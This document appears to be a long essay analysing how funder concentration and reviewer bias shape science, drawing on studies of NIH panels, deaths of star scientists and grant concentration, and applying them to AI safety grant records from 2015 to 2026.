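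They based a proposal's novelty on the share of its term pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal with 12 terms, for example, has 66 pairs. Fitting a straight line to the scores gave an estimated drop of 2.67 points from the least to the most novel proposal, but the relationship was not linear. Scores rose with novelty at first, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

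The novelty result is weaker evidence than the result on closeness, because researchers can't assign novelty at random. It rests on 689 scores for proposals from within the university, where the researchers could adjust for the author's publication record, the topic and the format of the proposal. They concede that highly novel proposals may be worse on average. If so, one would also expect them to be riskier, with a few excellent ones among the failures, and reviewers might then disagree about them more. The reviewers did not disagree more, so a funder would have learned little from these scores about which novel proposals had a chance of great success.

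The two results have opposite implications for the ecologist with an idea about AI agents. Few AI safety reviewers know enough about fisheries to be harsh about the details, but her combination of topics might put her proposal in the most novel fifth, which would count against it. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger, since all its reviewers were medical researchers and none was as unfamiliar with a proposal's subject as an AI researcher is with fisheries science.

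Differences between reviewers explained 19% of the variation in the experiment's scores, compared with 26% for differences between proposals. Averaging many reviewers' scores reduces the effect of drawing a generous or severe reviewer, but Boudreau and colleagues argue that it would not correct a prejudice against novelty that reviewers share.

### Bias and knowledge in the same reviewer

A reviewer who works on the same problem as an applicant may give her a high score because he can tell that the project is good, or because it would bring attention to his own speciality. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a way to separate these two reasons at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where panels of scientists assess applications.

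She treated a panel member's citation of an applicant's work as a sign that the two did closely related research. Each panel has permanent members, who tend to have more influence, and temporary ones. She compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent ones. Their applications were of similar quality by her measure, so if the applicants cited by more permanent members won more grants, the panel was probably favouring them. To test whether members knew more about research close to their own, she examined whether a panel's decisions predicted later citations better when a member did research closely related to the applicant's.

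She found that reviewers were both more biased about projects in their own area and better informed about them, and that their knowledge improved funding decisions slightly more than their bias harmed them. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. A funder that removes every conflict of interest would therefore treat subfields more equally but choose slightly worse projects.

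She measured quality narrowly, by counting citations to papers that the applicant published soon after the panel met and whose wording matched the application's title. This let her assess rejected applications as well as successful ones. Winning a grant did not seem to raise the score, since applications just above and just below the funding cutoff did equally well. But at least three-quarters of all applications scored zero. The measure favors projects that were already close to publication, and a new agenda that took five years to produce its first paper would score zero.

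Specialists were harsher than other reviewers in the medical school experiment but kinder at the NIH. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH panels know who the applicants are and discuss the proposals together, while their own reviewers judged anonymous proposals separately. Perhaps experts are more critical of a text but also favour people and subfields they feel loyal to. AI safety is small enough that reviewers will often recognise an applicant's work even when it is anonymous, so the NIH is probably the better comparison.

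Bias can also affect people who never come before a panel. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li points out that a researcher who expects a panel to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research or her application. This is another example of the rule of anticipated reactions. To observe this effect, one would have to remove a powerful person from a field and see who enters it.

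### What happens when an eminent scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists in the US who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about 41% died suddenly. The title refers to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die.

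For each of these stars, they took the papers the star had published as last author in the final five years of life. In the life sciences, the last author is the head of the laboratory. They then used a search tool that finds related articles by keywords and words in titles and abstracts, and treated each paper and its related articles as one small subfield. A 1998 paper on yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 72 related articles. Because the tool ignores citations and co-authorship, a subfield could include people who had never met the star.

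This produced 3,076 subfields. For comparison, Azoulay and colleagues built 31,142 more around similar papers by stars who were still alive. They used difference-in-differences, which measures how much a subfield changed after its star's death and subtracts the change in the comparison group over the same years. For example, if a subfield fell from ten papers a year to nine after its star died, while similar subfields fell from ten to eight, the death would be associated with one additional paper a year, even though the subfield's output fell.

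| Papers in the star's subfield | Change after the death, relative to comparison subfields |
|---|---|
| By the star's past collaborators | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, among the most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |
| By everyone else, among the least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (could be chance) |

Overall output rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. NIH grants followed the same pattern as papers. The effects grew over time, and after five years the additional work by non-collaborators fully offset the collaborators' decline.

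Most of the newcomers were outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield, rather than established rivals of the star. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and on literature from other areas. Their papers did not overturn accepted views in the subfield, but they were unusually influential, so the subfield had been missing valuable work while the star was alive.

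### Control over money and journals, or deterrence

Azoulay and colleagues found that the stars rarely had the opportunity to block outsiders' grants and papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel and another three edited journals, too few to have produced an effect across thousands of subfields.

After a star scientist died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13% in the star's subfields if the star had above-median citations, and by 4% otherwise. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the stars by NIH funding instead, the increases were 18% for the better-funded stars and 1% for the rest. They conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure was enough to keep outsiders away, even without a gatekeeper refusing them.

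Former collaborators may have had more direct control over who entered a subfield. Azoulay and colleagues compared how many outsiders entered the subfields of the most-cited star scientists under different conditions. The table shows how the number of papers by non-collaborators changed after the star's death.

| Characteristic of the subfield | Below median | Above median |
|---|---|---|
| Star's collaborators who sat on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
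| Editorials by the star's collaborators, a sign of influence at journals | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |
| Tendency of its authors to form closed circles of co-authors | +14% | +7% |
| Similarity of its papers to one another | +22% | +7% |

Outsiders entered less where the star's circle held more power or the subfield was more close-knit. These comparisons are only correlations, because stars were not randomly assigned friends on NIH panels, and some of the differences are too small to be statistically reliable. The first row looks most like gatekeeping in the ordinary sense, but relatively few subfields had such well-placed collaborators, and the 8% decline could easily be zero.

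Scientific credit goes to whoever solves a problem first, so researchers have reason to avoid one that a brilliant rival will probably solve before them. This alone could have deterred outsiders, even if they feared no hostility. It also fits the findings on total output, since the outsiders did not publish more overall after the star died. Their new papers therefore replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Whether science gained depends on the value of that other work, which nobody measured.

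Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age, so Planck's picture of an old guard that holds up progress is only partly right. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to keep their positions "a bit too long". In the published version, they decline to draw policy conclusions and add that gatekeeping may help a field in its early years by giving researchers shared assumptions and methods, and that the chance to lead a field may encourage people to take risks.

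### Winning or losing a grant by a narrow margin

A funder that ranks applicants and funds only those above a cutoff creates something close to an experiment. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same scores, so later differences between them probably result from the grant rather than from ability.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used this method on Dutch grants for early-career researchers. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), winners just above the funding line later accumulated more than twice as much funding as applicants just below it. Sociologists call this pattern the Matthew effect. It arose partly because winners had more resources to spend on further applications and partly because losers stopped competing.

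If the ecologist narrowly misses her first grant and never applies again, it makes no difference that a second funder would have supported her. One early decision can matter more than a count of funders suggests. However, the Dutch comparison covers only applicants close to the funding cutoff, and it tracks funding rather than research topics. Applicants on both sides of the cutoff may have wanted to do similar research. If so, the cutoff changed who did the research without changing which ideas the field explored.

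*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) looked for a similar effect in the United Kingdom. Applicants who won an early-career medical grant later brought in more research income than those who did not, but their academic output was otherwise no different overall. Women who won gained more citations and influence in their field than women who did not. The overall result is awkward for funders that treat past grants as evidence of talent, because an early award made the next one more likely without making the research measurably better.

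*Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) describes three possible benefits of a setback: failure may teach researchers something, spur them to work harder, or drive out the less determined, so that those who stay are unusually strong. If only determined applicants stay after a rejection, a study of gatekeepers that follows them and leaves out those who quit will make rejection look harmless or even beneficial.

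### Few funders and few recipients

"Funding concentration" can mean that a field's money comes from few funders or that it goes to few recipients, and either can occur without the other. If ten foundations of equal size all support the same two laboratories, a newcomer whom those laboratories have turned away can still apply to ten foundations, although this helps only if the foundations judge applications differently. If a single foundation divides its budget equally among a hundred researchers, she is much more likely to get a grant, but she has nowhere else to apply if the foundation refuses her.

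Research money can come from many funders and still go mostly to a minority of researchers, as it did in the Canadian province of Quebec. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, counted more than 900 organisations that gave grants to the province's university researchers between 1998 and 2012. Six public research councils provided about half of the money. About 20% of researchers in health and the social sciences received 80% of the funding in their fields, while in the natural sciences and engineering 25% of researchers received that share.

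Funding is also highly concentrated among recipients in the United States. *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* (2026) reports that the top 1% of researchers receive about 10% of the money from NIH project grants.

The number of funders in a field can also be a poor guide to how many people decide what gets funded. Azoulay and colleagues note that US life scientists get most of their funding from one agency, the NIH, which makes biomedicine as dependent on a single source as AI safety is often said to be. But the NIH divides its decisions among many separate panels of outside scientists, while a private foundation of the same size might leave them to three staff members.

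### Whether larger grants buy more research

Mongeon and colleagues wanted to know whether concentrating money on a minority of researchers pays off. They compared the annual funding of 12,720 researchers with the articles they published between 2000 and 2013, using a formula that economists apply to factories:

ln Q = ln α + β ln K

Here K is a researcher's funding, Q is the output, and α is a constant. The exponent β shows how output grows with funding. If β is 1, twice the funding goes with twice the output. If β is below 1, each additional dollar goes with less additional output than the one before, which economists call diminishing returns. For health researchers, β was 0.252 for the number of articles, so researchers with twice the funding published about 19% more articles (2^0.252 ≈ 1.19).

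The next table shows the other estimates converted in the same way. "Top-cited" articles are those among the most-cited 10% in their speciality. The paper also reports each calculation without statistical outliers, the researchers whose results had an unusually strong effect on the estimate.

| Field and output | Increase when funding doubles, all researchers | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Health, articles | 19% | 32% |
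| Health, top-cited articles | 18% | 56% |
| Natural sciences and engineering, articles | 25% | 90% |
| Natural sciences and engineering, top-cited articles | 18% | 133% |
| Social sciences, articles | 14% | 56% |
| Social sciences, top-cited articles | 6% | 30% |

Most of the figures are well below 100%, which supports the case for more and smaller grants. But the results for natural sciences and engineering depend on 60 of 3,142 researchers. Without them, returns are almost constant for articles and increase for top-cited articles. The calculation for all researchers also includes the fifth who had no grants. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so zero has to be replaced with a small number. The paper does not give that number, and a different one could change the estimates considerably.

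The 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much money as their colleagues on average and published about five times as many articles. Most of the best-funded researchers were senior and had important administrative duties, and many were deans or heads of department. Some may have lent their names to applications while others did the research. If so, a large grant to one person was in effect a modest grant to a team, and the apparent diminishing returns are partly due to how the funding was recorded.

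Mongeon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't infer causes. They did not adjust for age or team size, and counting articles misses some valuable results of a grant, such as trained students. Other research is consistent with their findings, however. They cite a study of 720 American bioscientists in which a 10% larger laboratory budget was associated with only 7.5% more articles. Parhizkari and Ghiasi (2026), in *Patterns of Research Funding Across Research Subjects*, cite a 2018 analysis of NIH grants in which less prestigious institutions produced 65% more publications per dollar.

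*The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023) found that life scientists with larger grants went on to produce more articles and more work on emerging topics. They had also been more productive before the grants, so the money may have been as much a result of their success as a cause of it. The paper concludes that funding people with strong records can generate more new topics, provided that the funder isn't concerned about the return on each yen. That might be reasonable for a funder with plenty of money and few promising applicants.

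Parhizkari and Ghiasi extend the Canadian evidence to 2024 by examining grants made since 2001 by the national council for natural sciences and engineering. Total funding rose while the number of projects fell, especially after 2017. They suggest that the money is going to fewer researchers, though they counted projects and not people. Support also shifted towards most areas of engineering and away from several pure sciences, including organic chemistry and space science. Theoretical physics and chemistry lost funding for training students but gained it in programmes that support partnerships with industry and other organisations. A funder with a growing budget can therefore still shrink some subjects without rejecting any particular idea in them. These figures don't show whether the council chose this direction or whether researchers and companies asked for it.

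### Whether funding creates brokers

Large grants may also change who connects a field. *Funding shapes the anatomy of scientific research* (Ma, Mondragón and Latora, 2015) analysed more than 43,000 projects supported between 1985 and 2013 by the United Kingdom's main public funder of engineering and physical sciences. Over that period, the funder moved towards fewer, much larger grants. The best-funded 20% of institutions received over 90% of the money.

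For each year, Ma and colleagues drew a network linking institutions that shared a funded project. They then scored how far each institution acted as a broker. The score is 1 if none of an institution's partners work with one another and lowest if all of them do, so it captures much the same idea as Burt's structural holes. Better-funded universities tended to score higher. As the funder's total budget grew, Imperial College London increasingly connected partners who had no ties to each other, while the partners of Heriot-Watt University, which received less money, became more closely linked. Both universities won more funding over the period.

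The leading universities also worked with one another more than they would have by chance. This well-connected core shrank from more than 25% of institutions to between 4% and 8%, while the ties within it became denser. Universities that spent more years in the core received more money and more citations.

The evidence is too weak to show that the funder turned a few universities into brokers. Budgets and brokerage both rose over time, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Universities may also have won grants because they already had varied partners. The network includes only partnerships that the funder paid for, so it leaves out rejected bids and informal contacts. For example, Imperial may have introduced its partners to one another without their ever sharing a grant.

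Other evidence suggests that money often follows existing strength. *Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (Klavans and Boyack, 2017) sorted over 58 million documents into 91,726 topics and matched them to $203 billion of project funding. A topic's prominence, which measures how much attention it is getting, explained over a third of the variation in how much money it received at the time or later. Germany's Excellence Initiative, a national programme, gives selected universities additional money. Most of the universities it chose already held leading or average positions in highly cited research, according to earlier work reviewed in *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"* (2025). In these cases, funders seem to reinforce a direction more than they set one. But earlier grants may have created some of that prominence, so a funder could be following a trend it helped start.

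### What transfers to AI safety

Most research on concentrated funding is about money that goes to few recipients within large public systems. In AI safety, the question is mostly about having few funders, and the diminishing returns found in Quebec are not evidence of whether one dominant philanthropist narrows a field. They are relevant to a smaller decision such a philanthropist faces, which is whether to give an established organisation another million dollars or start ten new projects. Even here the comparison is loose, because a team that trains or tests AI models may need a minimum amount of computing power before it can run any experiment, so its first dollars may achieve less than later ones.

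The studies of reviewers transfer better to AI safety because they concern how people judge proposals, not how many funders there are. A foundation grantmaker reading an unfamiliar proposal is in much the same position as a medical researcher scoring one, and may have the same distaste for the strangest fifth of proposals. Foundations can correct for this more freely, since they can tell staff to look for unusual work or let one enthusiast approve a grant. But a refusal may do the applicant more harm. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals even when there are large public agencies to apply to.

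Li found that insiders at the NIH favoured their own areas, but that removing them would still have made funding choices slightly worse. This complicates the case for having outsiders make a small field's funding decisions, which critics often propose because insiders favour their friends. In a field with only a few dozen experts on some topics, removing insiders could lose more knowledge than it would have at the NIH, but the insiders' bias could also be larger. No study has measured either effect for AI safety.

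Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with a different structure. They suggest that newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone or in very small groups, and that insiders will probably keep control where research needs expensive, specialised equipment. AI safety includes both kinds of research. Agent foundations resembles pure mathematics, and an outsider can start without special equipment, whereas research on the inner workings of a company's unreleased models depends on access that the company controls. If the pattern holds, famous researchers would have less influence in agent foundations than the life-science results suggest, and access would matter more than fame in research on unreleased models.

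A new funder could do less about deterrence than about the study's other findings. If outsiders avoid a topic because a celebrated researcher already works on it, having more foundations willing to fund them will not change that. An open invitation to challenge the leading approach might help, since outsiders would know that such work was wanted. However, AI safety is much younger than the fields in the study, and some of its topics may still benefit from a leader who sets common methods.

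Repeating the study in AI safety would be difficult. The yearly survey of the field lists about 70 agendas, while the study covered 3,076 subfields that lost a star. In an agenda that produces ten papers a year, a 9% increase is less than one paper, which would be indistinguishable from chance. The Dutch comparison is more practical. A funder that kept its scores could follow the applicants it narrowly rejected and narrowly accepted, and find out whether the rejected ideas were funded elsewhere, reappeared under someone else's name or vanished. With 30 applicants in each group, it could detect only large differences, but it would have a good chance of detecting a doubling of later funding.

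## What grant records show about AI safety, 2015 to 2026

AI safety has no public records like those that made the studies of medical research possible. Its funders publish some of their grants, often months late, and others combine the lists. The resulting counts can differ severalfold for the same funder in the same year, so no single count can show how much the field depends on one funder.

### Where the figures come from

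The largest public compilation of grant records is Trace, a database that the funding platform Manifund launched in 2026. According to *Announcing Trace*, it covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, from more than 700 funders. Manifund adds rough estimates for funders that don't publish their grants. For example, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Trace puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's lifetime giving at $47 million but lists individual grants for only 9% of that. AI assigns most of the labels that sort grants by cause, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. Trace is therefore better for finding an organisation's funders than for calculating how much funding an agenda received.

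A smaller dataset, released in July 2026, traces the genealogy of the field's research directions through 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. It includes 79 grant entries worth $763.6 million, sorted by direction, and yearly counts of papers. Some entries are individual grants, but others are a funder's total giving for a year or the whole budget of a government programme. The paper counts come from keyword searches, and the compiler describes them as only a proxy for research activity. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025, lists enough individual grants to check some of the dataset's figures.

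### The first large grants

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. The institute ran an open competition and awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, started funding the field the same year, with $1.19 million for technical safety. It gave $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017.

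Most of the 2017 total was a single grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. That was about four times what all 37 projects had received two years earlier. Because the money was for general support, the record doesn't show which research it paid for. In June 2017, three months after the grant, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on training AI systems from human judgements. The method, now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, became standard throughout the industry. The grant came too late to have prompted the paper, but it may have helped OpenAI develop the method afterwards.

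Grant totals also differ from what a field spends. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that all AI safety work cost about $9 million in 2017, roughly a fifth of what Open Philanthropy alone granted that year. Both figures could be right, because grant records usually list the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded, while the recipient spends it gradually. In 2019, for example, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University. Grants can therefore fall the following year without anyone having less to spend.

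Open Philanthropy's annual funding for technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. That year, an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the early work on agent foundations took place, and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave MIRI $4 million. The Future of Life Institute also received cryptocurrency worth $665 million that year, which *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out of its chart of the field's funding.

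### The collapse of FTX

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and shut down when FTX went bankrupt that November. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August. The July 2026 dataset lists $18.7 million for the same months, because it includes only grants to named recipients. By the higher estimate, the fund gave more per month than Open Philanthropy did in 2023. Many recipients of donations made after 11 August had to return them as part of the bankruptcy.

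The bankruptcy, like the deaths of eminent scientists that Azoulay and colleagues studied, was unrelated to the research. If the field's agendas depended on that funder, some should have shrunk in 2023.

The larger recipients mostly carried on. The forecasting group AI Impacts, which had received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey of AI researchers, won $341,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2023. The research laboratory Redwood Research received $6.6 million from the Future Fund and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In 2023 it received only $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy, so its recorded grants from the two funders fell by more than two-thirds. Redwood still set out AI control that year, an agenda on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It probably had money left from earlier grants to offset some of the loss.

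The field as a whole kept growing, from 427 safety papers in 2022 to 890 in 2023 in the July 2026 dataset. However, OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the interest it created could have hidden a great deal of damage. There is also no comparison group like the one Azoulay and colleagues built. The Future Fund was only nine months old, so not many agendas could have come to depend on it.

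The evidence is weakest for newcomers, who are probably hurt most by losing a funder. AI Impacts already had a track record that another funder could examine, but someone who had left a job for a first project and then had to return the grant might not appear in any later record. The FTX collapse suggests that established organisations can often replace a lost funder, but it doesn't show how many agendas disappeared before they had an organisation.

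### Government money from 2023

Governments began to spend substantial sums in 2023. In April the United Kingdom announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation put $20 million into a safety programme over 2023 and 2024, $5 million of which came from Open Philanthropy. Canada followed with C$50 million over five years for its own institute, and the British research agency ARIA followed with £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme.

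In the July 2026 dataset, governments account for $339 million of the $763.6 million in grants, or 44%. Its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. That is true of the announced sums, but they overstate how much money outside researchers can apply for. The British taskforce's work included international coordination and regulation, and much of an institute's budget pays its own staff. The UK institute's Alignment Project gives grants, but its fund of over £27 million also includes money from philanthropic funders and AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

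### The growth of 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It says it is increasing its funding mainly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because organisations need time to grow before other donors' money reaches the field.

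Other funders are growing too. The table gives the estimates in Manifund's bulletin as of 1 November 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
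| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Five smaller funders | $17M | $53M |
| Total | $566M | $1,852M |

The figures for 2026 vary in quality. The SFF has published the recommendations that make up its $64 million. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but had not listed them by November. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, stated its $200 million target in job advertisements it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers its interests outside AI.

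Much of the new money goes to a few recipients. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for work on global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include almost $300 million for three organisations: $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI.

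Small grants have also become more common, though they add up to far less. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began giving grants on a large scale in 2026, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, an average of about $7,200. The Long-Term Future Fund, for years the usual source of small grants to individuals, gave $5–6 million a year until 2024 and closed in August 2026. Its parent organisation replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund, which expects to give about $4 million this year.

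An outsider such as the ecologist can apply to only some of these funders. Six of the 13 in Manifund's table accept general applications: the SFF, Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, the GTR AI Safety Fund, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund. Together they expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient Giving takes applications mostly on topics it has listed, and finds most of its grants through its own research. Funding for the field has more than tripled in a year, but most of it goes to people whom a funder has found or whose work fits a published list of topics.

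### How large is the largest funder's share?

Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder by every count, but its share ranges from less than a quarter to nearly three-quarters.

| What the count includes | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| All grants in the July 2026 dataset, including government budgets | 23% |
| Only philanthropic grants in that dataset | 43% |
| The three main grantmaking funds in 2023 | 57% |
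| The same funds plus companies, universities and other donors in 2023 | 32% |
| The 13 funders in Manifund's table, 2025 | 72% |
| The same 13 funders, expected in 2026 | 54% |

Part of the variation comes from whose money is counted. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants in 2023 at $46 million, against $30 million from the SFF and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. It also estimates that four AI companies spent about $32 million a year on their own safety teams, with a plausible range of $19 million to $54 million. Company spending belongs in a total of what is spent on AI safety research, but not in a total of the grants available to independent researchers. The field is much more concentrated when only those grants are counted.

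The totals depend just as much on how AI safety is defined. The July 2026 dataset lists $28 million in technical grants from Open Philanthropy for 2024, a figure taken from the public grants database. Open Philanthropy said "about $50 million", and Coefficient Giving's $168 million for the same year also includes security and field-building, such as training programmes. Comparing the $28 million with the $81.7 million for 2021 would make it look as if the funder was abandoning the field.

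The public database is also incomplete. For 2026, Manifund found 88 grants in the two relevant funds, worth $287 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in August alone. The large grants to Resolution and Redwood are missing. Records can change later. The 2025 total for one of the two funds dropped from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, probably because staff changed some grants' dates or categories.

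Coefficient Giving's share of funding is expected to fall from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, which would be good news for researchers who want more than one place to apply, but this depends on other funders giving as much as they plan. If those funders give only half that much and Coefficient Giving gives its full $1 billion, its share will be 70%.

Counting funders also hides shared donors. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The SFF long relied on Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Moskovitz joined him in 2026 and is providing $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the main round, or 46%. He is also contributing to Lightcone Commons, which uses a version of the SFF's method. Adding these sums to Coefficient Giving's would raise its share only from 54% to about 56%. The evaluators are separate, so applicants still get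 an independent judgement. But if Moskovitz lost his fortune or his interest in AI safety, the largest funder and one of its main alternatives would both shrink.

Critics outside the field have also tried to add up its money. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has mapped the organisations that warn about AI catastrophe, traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and FTX's founder Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Fortune (2025). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, cited her research as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Her count includes hundreds of groups that campaign for strict regulation or moratoriums, so it covers more than research funding. Totals also depend heavily on which donations are included, since the Future of Life Institute's $665 million alone is two-thirds of $1 billion. Weiss-Blatt published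 a new count in October 2026, but it combines past grants with projected ones, so it can't be used to calculate a share. She and the field's own record-keepers agree that a few people supply most of the philanthropic money.

### Did money or research come first?

Interpretability looks like the clearest case of research that grew without the main funders. The July 2026 dataset lists 34 papers on the subject in 2020 and 657 in 2025, but only $1.04 million in grants. According to the dataset, interpretability has 37 times as many papers as one would expect from its funding.

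The dataset's funding total for interpretability is too low because it omits a $2.6 million interpretability grant that Open Philanthropy made in November 2023 to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists this grant among its examples. The grant is two and a half times the dataset's total for the whole agenda. Adding it brings the total to at least $3.64 million and cuts the factor of 37 to about 11. Including general support for laboratories that do some interpretability would reduce the factor further.

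The dataset has similar gaps elsewhere. It shows no funding before 2024 for evaluations, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. But in 2023 the SFF gave $882,000 to Apollo Research and $325,000 to ARC Evals, which both specialise in evaluations. The dataset also shows governance funding growing 46-fold between 2018 and 2023, so it must leave out the $55 million for the Georgetown institute. Its dates are useful, but we can't use it to rank agendas by funding.

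The dates suggest that philanthropic money came late to interpretability. The "Circuits" articles that began the modern version of the agenda started to appear in March 2020, more than three years before the grant to EleutherAI. Much of the early work took place inside OpenAI and later Anthropic, where a research director's refusal might have stopped it but an outside funder's would not have. Open Philanthropy may still have influenced the work indirectly, since it had given OpenAI $30 million three years before the first article appeared.

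Work on evaluations also began before most of the money arrived. ARC Evals started in 2022 and Apollo in 2023. An analysis of Open Philanthropy's grants database found that 68% of its technical safety grants in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI systems. If the technical total was $28 million, that share is about $19 million. However, the July 2026 dataset includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations.

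That 68% is the best sign in the records that a funder influenced what researchers worked on. Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals on benchmarks for AI agents in November 2023, so many of the grants probably went to people who responded to it. But new government institutes wanted the same kind of work, and some researchers would have moved into it anyway. The percentage also depends on which total is used. The $19 million is only 11% of the $168 million that Coefficient Giving reports for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024.

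Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $9.4 million in 2021 and another $10.7 million in 2022, before Redwood had set out the AI control agenda. The funder was backing a group of people who later changed direction. It could not have been choosing AI control, which didn't yet exist in that form. A funder can have a great deal of influence this way without any view about which agenda is best, and a database that sorts grants by topic won't show that influence.

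Small funders sometimes support an organisation before large ones do. In August 2023, four of Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received more than a thousand times as much from Coefficient Giving, according to a Manifund appeal for donations. Manifund chose a success for its appeal, and the records don't show how many similar grants failed. Still, the case shows that a new organisation could start with the agreement of a few individuals and get funding from the largest funder three years later.

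Funders seem more likely to have starved agent foundations of money than any other agenda. In the July 2026 dataset, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. Its compiler suggests that abstract theory stopped convincing donors once large language models dominated the field. The percentages make the decline look steeper than it was, because the share fell mainly as other work grew. Foundations and strategy accounted for six of the nine events in the first period and about five of at least 82 in the later one.

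MIRI did not run out of money either. Its two cryptocurrency donations in 2021 totaled $19.6 million, enough for more than two and a half years at its budget of about $7.5 million a year, but in 2024 it turned from technical research to communications and policy. At least in MIRI's case, the decline seems to reflect a change of mind more than a refusal by grantmakers. But the donations would not have helped independent researchers who wanted to continue the work elsewhere, and the shrinking of the Long-Term Future Fund may have mattered more to them.

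Some funding for mathematical and conceptual work returned in 2026. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman found an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The much smaller Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that accept correction. More than 100 people applied to its first round, and eight of them shared $132,000. Some applicants may have thought of their projects only after seeing the announcement.

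### Future money and the fortunes of AI companies

The next wave of philanthropic money will likely come from the companies whose products the field studies. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three groups of charitable commitments at the company. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. Employees have pledged some of their own shares, which Anthropic matches. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the company's filing describes these pledges as revocable and not legally binding.

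The first two groups were worth about $156 billion when the shares traded at $95, and about $144 billion four days later at $87.64. Each dollar on the share price adds or removes about $1.6 billion, which is more than the $1 billion Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but even 1% of $144 billion would be $1.4 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare are also hoping for a share.

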